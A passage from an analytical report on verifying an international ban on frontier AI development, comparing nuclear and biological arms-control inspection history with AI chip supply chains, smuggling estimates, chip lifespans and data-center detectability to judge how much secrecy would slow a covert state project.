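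However, rivals that stopped under the treaty could resume as soon as they learned of the project. If the treaty had left their chips in place, they would have hundreds of times more compute than the cheater. The cheater would have to reach something decisive before they caught up. Byrnes thinks the last stretch would take two years at most, which would leave rivals little time to respond. If the cheater used today's methods, which depend more on compute, rivals would have a better chance of catching up.

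The answer is also hard to reconcile with Byrnes's version of the fourth premise. If a gaming computer is enough, tens of thousands of groups could break the ban, and the cheating state would be only one of them. The case for a hidden state project is strongest when a capability costs too much for a university laboratory but a government could develop it on hidden chips. Kokotajlo's imagined shutdown falls in that range, since better algorithms let 100,000 hidden chips do what would have taken 1 to 10 million when the shutdown began.

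## The case that weapons history gives a method but no number

The arguments for a larger and a smaller secrecy penalty both depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how many chips a state could hide and how much better algorithms will get. Other researchers avoid relying on those quantities by studying how states checked that rivals kept arms agreements and applying the same reasoning to AI. None of them calculates a secrecy penalty, so the claim that history provides no number is partly an inference from how they use it.

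Iraq's ceiling of about 4 on how much secrecy slows a project would carry over to AI only if AI projects suffer the same delays to about the same degree. The method is to ask of an AI project what an inspector would have asked about Iraq: which step is hardest to hide, how long the cheater needs after taking it, and whether anyone would find out in time to respond. Those questions make sense for any project that takes time and leaves traces, even if the answers are very different.

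### Baker's study of nuclear verification

The most detailed early example comes from Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, wrote it mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and looked for violations that the monitors caught or missed:

| Agreements | Main way of checking | Caught | Missed or doubtful |
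| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonproliferation treaties, in which states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons | States declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the accounts | Plutonium that North Korea had not declared; undeclared activity in Iran | Secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; Yugoslav research; South Korean purchases |
| US limits on arms with the Soviet Union, later Russia | Satellites, and in later treaties also data exchanges and on-site inspections | A banned Russian missile | No known violation on a large scale |
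| Bans on nuclear tests | Sensors that pick up explosions from far away, now about 300 stations | All six known North Korean tests, though North Korea never signed the full ban | A possible test in 1979, before the present network existed |

Baker's main finding is that the strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. This is limited evidence, because very few states tried to cheat on those systems. The Russian missile is the only serious secret violation that either side alleged under the three US–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. The United States raised it about five years after development began, but apparently before Russia had finished testing, and Baker tentatively judged that the monitoring had been adequate.

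The weaker systems failed more often, and in a way that is directly relevant to covert AI. From the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard agreements let inspectors check the nuclear material a state had declared. Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret sites instead, and Iraq put some of its program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The negotiators had not designed the agreements to find undeclared sites. According to the experts Baker cites, they assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report these, that most states couldn't manage the technology alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere.

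After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's program, the IAEA negotiated voluntary Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more information and, with some exceptions, access to any location in a country that adopts one. Baker calls them nearly untested, since nobody knows of a state that tried to build a secret plant for making bomb material while one was in force. Inspectors still depend on outside help to know where to look. They have investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran they acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq they had special powers after its defeat.

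### What Baker concluded for AI

Baker limited his conclusions to rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms built into the chips to help inspectors check how their owners use them. For each likely objection, he asked whether a nuclear verification system had worked despite a problem at least as hard. Companies will worry about exposing secrets, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

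Baker's answer was a qualified yes, if governments and companies prepare. They need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data or creating security holes. They also need an early, incomplete verification system with legal powers that they can extend quickly when the political will appears. Baker recommended starting with an incomplete system because every one of the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced a weaker one.

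The test shows that states once accepted burdens of this size, but not that they would accept them for AI. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapons could do, while Baker thought states gave AI security fairly low priority and would accept only lighter burdens. He also noted that nuclear inspectors had never needed to check what a piece of software was doing, so there is no precedent to copy for that task.

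### Later work on the method

Baker's study is an early statement of an approach he has since revised with colleagues at RAND and elsewhere. The revised approach, described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), no longer relies on chip mechanisms alone. It has six largely independent layers of checking: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It also separates the search for hidden data centers from the checking of declared ones, a distinction the early nuclear agreements neglected.

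The technical layers mostly work on chips that inspectors already know about, so for hidden sites the plan relies mainly on people and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider these human and intelligence layers the closest to ready, but rate their effectiveness as unclear. They expect cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. Their working paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If Byrnes is right about gaming computers, a covert project could be far too small for the paper to cover.

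Christina Krawec approached the question from the other end, starting with the IAEA's existing tools. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of them and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She considered how hard each would be to build, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show the range:

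- A database of public information, like the one in which the IAEA collects news, scientific papers and trade reports. She rated this highly feasible, because independent researchers could set it up without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reports beyond what the rules demand. She gave this a medium rating, because AI companies already publish some safety information but would have to agree to publish more.
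- A complete list of the hardware in each data center, like the lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. She rated this low, because no international body has the power to demand it.

These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how likely it is to catch a cheater. The database is the easiest to introduce, but a competent covert project would try to stay out of the public sources the database draws on. The hardware list would be much more useful for noticing missing chips, but it needs an institution that doesn't exist.

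In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University compared inspection rules across 33 treaties, which contained 99 compliance mechanisms. Two-party treaties had the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, while treaties among many states used an international body about half the time. International bodies were eight or nine times more likely to use remote monitoring. The group recommended continuous monitoring for AI, with site visits when something looks wrong. These counts describe what negotiators agreed to, which may differ from what worked.

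### Why states refuse inspections

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, August 2026) that the analogy between AI and arms control is "methodological, not strategic". He means that arms control scholars have useful ways to think about what inspectors can see, what they might learn by accident, and how much doubt a government can accept. He doesn't think states' reasons for restraint carry over. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable, whereas the winner of an AI race might hope for a lasting monopoly.

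In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves the balance of power where it was. A state could remove the other side's fear of cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating can also see weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

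Iraq after 1991 is their clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was supporting his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships because spies could count them without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly equipped it was.

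Daley thinks that AI makes this problem worse. Records that show whether a company ran a forbidden training run might also reveal how quickly its country can mobilise computing power, and better AI analysis will extract more from the same records. Governments will respond by sharing less, and opponents of a treaty will use the resulting doubt to demand more access. He recommends systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information, but says it is conjecture whether they can work against a determined state.

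### Whether a government can do without the number

A government that joins an AI treaty has to decide how many inspectors to pay for. Baker shows that it can work out part of the answer without a secrecy penalty. Suppose inspectors pick chips at random from the official records and check that each one is where the records put it. The number they must check in a year is roughly:

F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

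The number of checks inspectors need each year depends on how many chips are on record, how many a cheater would need to remove for a serious violation, the desired chance of catching at least one missing chip, and how many times a year inspectors repeat the sampling. With the *AI 2040* figures of 200 million chips on record and 500,000 missing, inspectors need to check only about 920 chips for a 90% chance of finding a gap. Repeating this every month takes about 11,000 checks a year. Baker's example, with 2.5 billion chips and a smaller violation, needs 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. He roughly estimates that the IAEA examines 140,000 items a year. This sampling can't find chips that never appeared in the records.

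The formula has no term for the speed of a hidden project, but F depends on that speed. The IAEA inspects some materials monthly and others every three or twelve months, because it wants to find a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. Someone choosing F for AI needs at least a rough estimate of how long a cheater would take. For declared chips the estimate can be very rough, because monthly checks are cheap and frequent enough for most plausible timelines. Coe and Vaynman leave inspection costs out of their model because they consider those costs usually negligible compared with the costs of arming or war.

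Daley answers that governments have never had a technical number for this. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The example also shows the weakness of his answer, because the talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

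The penalty matters more when a government has to decide whether a treaty is safe to sign. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state will keep a deal if cheating costs it more than it gains. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the condition is:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, G is what it gains from success compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. A secrecy penalty of 2 doubles the expected time to success, which halves λ. With invented values of S = 1, G = 4 and k = 0.1, and a λ of 0.2 without any penalty, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is:

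| Secrecy penalty | λ | Chance of detection needed in each period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.20 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 5% |

A cautious government could avoid guessing by assuming that secrecy does not hinder a cheater and demanding the 63%. This would be sensible if inspections revealed only compliance, since Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is then always possible, however fast the other side could arm. But when inspections also reveal secrets, the extra access might make the other side refuse a treaty that would have been safe with weaker monitoring.

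So a government can probably plan chip inspections without an estimate of the penalty, but it will struggle to negotiate without one. A range based on chips and algorithms would be more relevant than an estimate taken from Iraq. Daley suggests that governments, companies and scientists start testing monitoring systems together before they negotiate, to see what the systems detect, what they leak and how quickly they give warning. Those tests would help to estimate τ but would be of little help with λ.

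## AI chips compared with fissile material

A hidden project's speed depends partly on how much of its main input it can get. For a bomb that input is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and for a frontier AI model it is mostly chips. Very few companies can make the chips, which some people cite as a reason to expect secrecy to hinder AI projects more than it hindered weapons programs. Others expect it to hinder them less, because those companies have already sold millions of chips.

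After a ban, a cheater who needed new chips would probably have more trouble than Iraq had with uranium, but one who could use chips it already owned would have less.

### Two supply chains

| Step | What it produces | Who can do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium mining | Concentrated natural uranium | Many countries have ore |
| Conversion | A uranium compound, usually a gas, that enrichment machines can process | Countries with an ordinary chemical industry |
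| Enrichment | Uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 | More than a dozen countries have managed it |
| Chip design | The layout of the circuits | Mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| Lithography machines | Tools that print circuits on silicon | For the finest circuits, only ASML (Netherlands) |
| Logic fabrication | The silicon that does the calculations | For advanced chips, almost only TSMC (Taiwan) |
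| High-bandwidth memory | Stacked memory that feeds data to the logic | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | A finished device that joins logic and memory | Mainly TSMC |

A determined country can learn each step of producing bomb-grade uranium. South Africa, which secretly built a bomb, mined its own ore. Iraq failed at enrichment, but its own engineers could at least attempt it, and R. Scott Kemp of MIT has argued that many states could build simple centrifuges without foreign help.

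Chip design is fairly open to newcomers. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from the German China-research institute MERICS, describes several Chinese design companies, though they still need Western design software. Only a few suppliers can perform the later steps. A state that hides a design office still has no chips to run a model on until someone fabricates the processors, makes the memory and connects the two.

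*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is the most thorough study of what this means for a ban. (A GPU is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) It concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, and in the worst case could halt production, because so few factories are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If dangerous AI came to need less compute, a cheater could use simpler chips from a smaller factory, but they expect inspectors would still find the factory more easily than the data center it supplied. They considered only technical feasibility, so their conclusion assumes that Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the companies would all cooperate.

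The need for foreign suppliers raises the penalty for developing AI covertly, by an amount that depends on what the state could have bought openly. A rich country without chip factories can normally order as many chips as it can pay for, but under a ban it would have to rely on smuggled ones. A country already under export controls has less to lose, because its open program is also short of chips.

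### Chips already in private hands

Governments owned nearly all fissile material at first, and American law barred private ownership until 1964. Companies, by contrast, have owned AI chips from the start. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An inspector could start with these five companies, which keep good records, but the other 29% is spread much more widely.

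Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate how much might be missing:

| Owner | Frontier AI chips (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

These figures seem to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. According to Epoch AI, "everyone else" includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed computing projects, businesses that buy their own machines, and research institutions such as the US national laboratories.

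Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million without a named owner. That would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

The figure of a million chips that would resist tracing is a judgement based on uncertain data. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and inflated the "everyone else" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the whole estimate of what might be hidden. The count also leaves out gaming chips, which would matter a great deal if Byrnes is right that AI will need little hardware.

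A more serious problem is that the limit applies better to a smuggler than to a government. The ownership data don't cover where the chips are. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that separately, but only by country. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China since 2022. A state that cheated would probably start with chips that its own companies had bought legally. All 1.12 million Chinese H100-equivalents could appear in the accounts on the day an agreement began, and some could disappear a week later unless inspectors had already recorded which building held each one. That stock may also grow. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the H200 is the most powerful AI chip that the United States has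 approved for sale there.

A million H100-equivalents is 5% of the current total. That is above the 0.1% to 1.4% that the AI Futures Project thinks China could take, and twice the upper end of MIRI's guess. Much of the difference from the AI Futures figure comes from timing. If a cheater hid a million now and never added more, its share of the 200 million that the team expects by 2029 would be 0.5%, which is within the team's range.

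The existing stock of chips reduces the disadvantage of working in secret, because a cheater could hide chips it already had and skip the buying that slowed weapons programs. Iraq had also bought uranium openly, but the IAEA had records of that uranium, and no inspector keeps such records for chips.

Failing to account for a few percent of a stockpile isn't unusual in arms control. Outsiders' estimates of Russia's highly enriched uranium are uncertain by many tonnes, and each tonne contains 40 significant quantities of 25 kilograms, each enough for a bomb. An unexplained gap is less dangerous for chips, at least with today's methods, because 25 chips are too few to develop an AI system of concern.

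### Smuggling into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how many chips can be moved against a powerful government's wishes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

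Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled AI chips by combining two methods. The first starts with criminal indictments and press investigations of chips that left legal channels. These add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI reduced to allow for false allegations and then raised to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the amount each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on press reports, some of them about the same chips.

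The least certain number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without any discount for false allegations, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 if 80% were detected and 3 million if 10% were.

Other evidence suggests that much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched shipping and procurement records and found about $15 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had probably reached China. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the problem. US prosecutors accuse employees of one server maker, Supermicro, of diverting $2.5 billion worth,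 more than 100 times what C4ADS found.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, China received more than 500,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute, most of it in 2024 and 2025. The hidden project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents.

A covert project would face some obstacles that these smugglers didn't. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertised them openly. The smugglers had to deceive American officials and suppliers, but nobody in China was looking for the chips once they arrived. Under a treaty, China would have promised to look for them, and foreign inspectors might be looking too.

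The smuggling trade also gives a rough measure of what secrecy costs. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. That markup is modest next to what Iraq spent, though it would probably rise if both governments were trying to stop the sales.

Sellers' checks have found gaps in chip tracking but haven't closed them. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the site, but Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips as diverted. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference doesn't prove that 50,000 chips went to China, which remains an allegation. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked his country to monitor every Nvidia shipment it received (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia promised tighter rules,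 which would be closer to a tracking system than anything that existed when Epoch AI's smuggling cases began.

### Chips made in China

China is the only country under these controls that can make AI chips in large numbers. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

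Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. China's memory makers still produce little high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei fits half of its chips with slower memory available in China. Another 430,000 use Korean memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and 80,000 more use smuggled memory. By these numbers, a third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile will run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's compute output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

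Lithography is the other constraint. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

A covert project doesn't need to match American companies, although commentators usually cite these numbers to show that China can't. The hidden project in *AI 2040* would take 57% of one year's Huawei output, or a tenth of each year's output for a little under six years. Even 1% of what Nvidia makes this year would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. The chokepoints therefore limit the size of an open Chinese program, but they wouldn't stop the Chinese government from equipping a hidden one of the size researchers worry about.

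No other country that might cheat has this option. The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States each host only part of the supply chain, so a secret project in one would need help from companies in the others. States such as Iran and North Korea have no significant part of it, so for them the chokepoint works much as Koopmanschap and Barten describe, except for smuggled chips and chips already in the country.

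With Chinese chips, inspectors would have to work inside China. The domestic supply chain is narrow too. In 2025 MERICS described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make advanced 7-nanometre chips, so a few factory visits might cover most of the chain. But inspectors would have to know how many working chips each factory makes. Some silicon always comes out defective, and a factory could report good chips as scrap. Inspectors would therefore need to audit the scrap as well as the finished chips. A factory that scraps 40% of its output but reports 46% would hide a tenth of its good chips.

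Chinese chips would also use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume for Nvidia's hardware. A hidden project using Huawei chips would therefore need about twice the electricity for the same computing power.

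### Storing material and running chips

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years and plutonium-239 about 24,000 years, so a state can store either for decades. Some bomb designs also use tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, but a first weapon doesn't need it.

Chips don't last nearly as long as fissile material. Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six years. The project in *AI 2040*, which would take fourteen years by one reader's dates, would have to replace its chips two to four times. That may overstate the problem, since companies often retire working chips when newer ones become cheaper to run. A cheater who couldn't get replacements would keep using the old ones until they broke.

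Even chips that never fail lose value as everyone else buys better ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of compute grew at the same pace, a hidden stockpile that started with 5% of it and added no chips would hold 2% after one year, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three.

This dilution happens only if the agreement lets chip production continue, as the AI Futures plan does. If production stopped completely, the public and hidden stocks would age together, and the hidden share would change only if one side maintained its chips better.

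Ageing and the need to keep chips running both put a covert AI project at a greater disadvantage than a covert weapons program. Once an enrichment plant has produced 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the state can shut it down and still have the material for a bomb. Chips in storage produce nothing, so a hidden AI project has to use electricity and give off heat until it finishes building its model, and again whenever it uses the model.

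Chips have one advantage here. The uranium in one bomb can't go into another, whereas the same chips can train one model after another and then run copies of the result. A cheater may also need them only briefly. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would forbid training runs above a fixed number of operations. The ceilings range from 10^24 operations, in MIRI's draft, to 10^27. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at full speed hidden chips would reach the ceilings in these times:

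| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

Real training runs would take perhaps two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. The table shows why such a low limit on chips makes sense when the ceiling on training is also low, because a cheater with 10,000 hidden chips could exceed that ceiling in a little over a day, long before most of the chips wore out.

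Breaking the rule once would gain the cheater little, though. The long delays in *AI 2040* come from years of frontier experiments, for which chip wear and electricity matter much more.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

The balance between these effects depends mostly on how many chips could go missing and how long they would last. Both can be measured, though nobody has yet measured them well.

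*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain instead of relying on the discovery of secret data centers. It describes two methods. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras, which governments could begin immediately. Chips could also report their approximate locations by measuring how long messages take to travel to servers in known places. This would require better security, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. The obvious way to test whether a registry can reveal missing chips is to run a trial with a known number of gaps.

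In a trial, several companies could enter a million chips in a register, and an organiser could secretly remove 2,500 of them, the same 0.25% share as in *AI 2040*. Inspectors would again need about 920 random checks, according to Baker's formula. The trial would show whether that many is still enough when staff swap labels, move machines between rooms or blame a missing chip on a repair.

The organiser should also keep some chips out of the register, since random checks can't find those. Inspectors would have to trace them through factory shipments, invoices and customs records. They could also cross-check against memory deliveries. Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so the number of stacks that memory makers deliver limits how many Blackwells can exist. This wouldn't work for the Huawei chips that don't use high-bandwidth memory.

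A trial like this would measure the share of missing chips that investigators find, which Epoch AI had to guess. If they found most of the planted gaps within a few months, a hidden stock of a million chips would look implausible, and the case for a large penalty would be stronger. If they found only a quarter, a cheater could expect to keep most of what it took. The result would be more convincing if an intelligence agency played the cheater, because a company that volunteers for a trial has little practice at deceiving inspectors and little reason to try hard.

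Data on chip wear should be easier to get, because large cloud companies know how many of their chips fail at each age and could publish the figures without revealing much about their models. If most chips still worked after ten years, a state could hide a stock before a ban and use it for nearly the whole life of a slow project. If most failed within six years, the state would need a steady supply of smuggled or domestic chips, and each delivery would give inspectors another chance to detect the project.

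## Data centers compared with enrichment plants and biological laboratories

A state that has kept some chips out of the official accounts still needs a building with electricity and cooling to run them. The secrecy penalty depends heavily on whether that building reveals the project. If large sites are easy to find, a covert project has to stay small and therefore slow; otherwise, it can grow about as fast as its chip supply allows.

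Satellites can find plutonium reactors, but centrifuge plants and biological weapons factories can pass for ordinary industry. A big data center is more like a reactor in how easily satellites can find it. Inspectors learn less inside a data center than inside a centrifuge plant or biological weapons factory, though, because a finished computation leaves no physical trace of what it was.

### Size, power and cover

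The centrifuge figures in this table come from Habib (2007), *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, and assume 1,000 P-2 machines, a Pakistani design. The data center figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Biological plants vary too much for a typical number, so that column describes a factory like the one Iraq built at Al Hakam.

| | Small centrifuge plant | Biological weapons plant | Data center |
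| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | Varies | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Floor area | About 500 m² | A few factory buildings | About 2,000 m² |
| Power use | About 200 kW | Similar to a food or drug factory | About 10 MW |
| Signs outside | Weak electromagnetic emissions and tiny uranium releases | Very few | Heat, cooling equipment, power supply |
| Evidence inside | Particles of enriched uranium | Organisms, equipment, supplies | Chips and cables, but no physical record of past work |
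| Civilian cover | Reactor fuel | Vaccines, medicines, animal feed | Cloud computing, commercial AI |

The data center uses about 50 times as much electricity as the centrifuge plant, in a building four times the size.

Estimates of how much power centrifuge plants use per square metre vary widely. Habib's figures work out at 400 watts, while Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, gave 160 for a typical plant, about as much as a restaurant. The National Academies described a plant with ten times the output of Habib's that would need only 300 kilowatts for 10,000 square metres, or 30 watts per square metre. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different machines, or because only some include things like air conditioning. The data center in the table uses 5,000 watts per square metre, more than 12 times the highest of these estimates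 and half the 10,000 that Wood and colleagues give for gaseous diffusion, the older and much less efficient way to enrich uranium.

### Finding a centrifuge plant

Kemp thinks nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help and without anyone noticing. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, wrote that centrifuges make it "enormously difficult" to detect a secret program. In a passage quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp describes how much enrichment plants have shrunk. In 1945 the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Its workforce peaked at about 12,000. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that fitted in a high-school cafeteria, ran on one diesel generator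 and enriched enough uranium for a bomb every year. In 2014 Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

Habib's figures of 500 square metres and 200 kilowatts fit that description well. Kemp's evidence was also broad: he studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. But the $20 million price applies to a state that can already run a research program, and Kemp thought Libya and possibly Iraq could not run one. Iraq spent at least 50 times as much on enrichment without succeeding.

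A plant this small is hard to detect with instruments. Wood and colleagues judged that infrared imaging could not find one. Habib calculated that electromagnetic radiation from the centrifuge motors should be detectable from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away if nothing shields it. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometres, so even at the longer range, an agency would need to take measurements from at least 58,000 places to cover the country.

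Environmental sampling works much better, but mostly at close range. Natural uranium contains almost exactly the same share of uranium-235 everywhere on Earth, so a particle with much more than 0.7% must have come from an enrichment process. Inspectors wipe filter paper over a wall or the inside of a tank, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. The National Academies considered it highly likely that sampling would reveal any significant enrichment at a site inspectors can enter.

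Environmental sampling is much less useful for finding a site in the first place. The National Academies cite a 1999 IAEA study that estimated a centrifuge plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even with releases at the top of that range, a network of 26 air-sampling stations would cover only a tiny part of a million square kilometres of the Middle East. The same number of stations would have a good chance of detecting a plant that separates plutonium, because those plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect more than 100 kilometres downwind.

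### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and six months later Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants. By then the program was more than 15 years old, according to Wood and colleagues. It had started with blueprints and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied European designs.

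IAEA inspectors then visited and found traces of highly enriched uranium. Wood and colleagues write that the traces suggested some of the equipment came from abroad, presumably already contaminated. So the samples proved that someone had enriched uranium, but not that Iran had. Iran later admitted to small enrichment tests in 1999 and 2002 that it should have reported.

Fordow is a smaller plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew of it. American officials said intelligence agencies had been following it for years. It had not enriched any uranium, so the three governments cited its size as evidence that it was meant for weapons. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to produce material for roughly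 one bomb a year.

That makes Fordow the closest known case to Kemp's cafeteria plant. Iran was using a version of the P-1, an older Pakistani centrifuge. According to Habib's article, a P-1 does 1 to 3 units of enrichment work a year and a P-2 does 5, so Fordow's 3,000 machines would do the work of 600 to 1,800 P-2s. Western agencies still found the plant more than two years before it started enriching.

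This seems to count against Kemp, but only partly. Neither Natanz nor Fordow was operating when outsiders discovered it, so the discoveries must have come from people, purchases or construction work rather than emissions from enrichment. Foreign agencies had also been watching Iran closely since 2002, and a state that attracted less suspicion might have hidden its plants better.

### Al Hakam

A biological weapons plant can be hard to identify even when inspectors are standing in it. Iraq began building Al Hakam in 1988 and made anthrax and botulinum toxin there before the Gulf War. When inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament, first visited in 1991, Iraq told them the plant was for making animal feed from microbes. This was plausible because the same fermenters can do both, and after the war Iraq did use the site for civilian products.

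The inspectors were suspicious because the site was remote and well guarded for a feed factory, and its buildings stood unusually far apart. But a government can guard a factory for good or bad reasons, and the inspectors found nothing conclusive.

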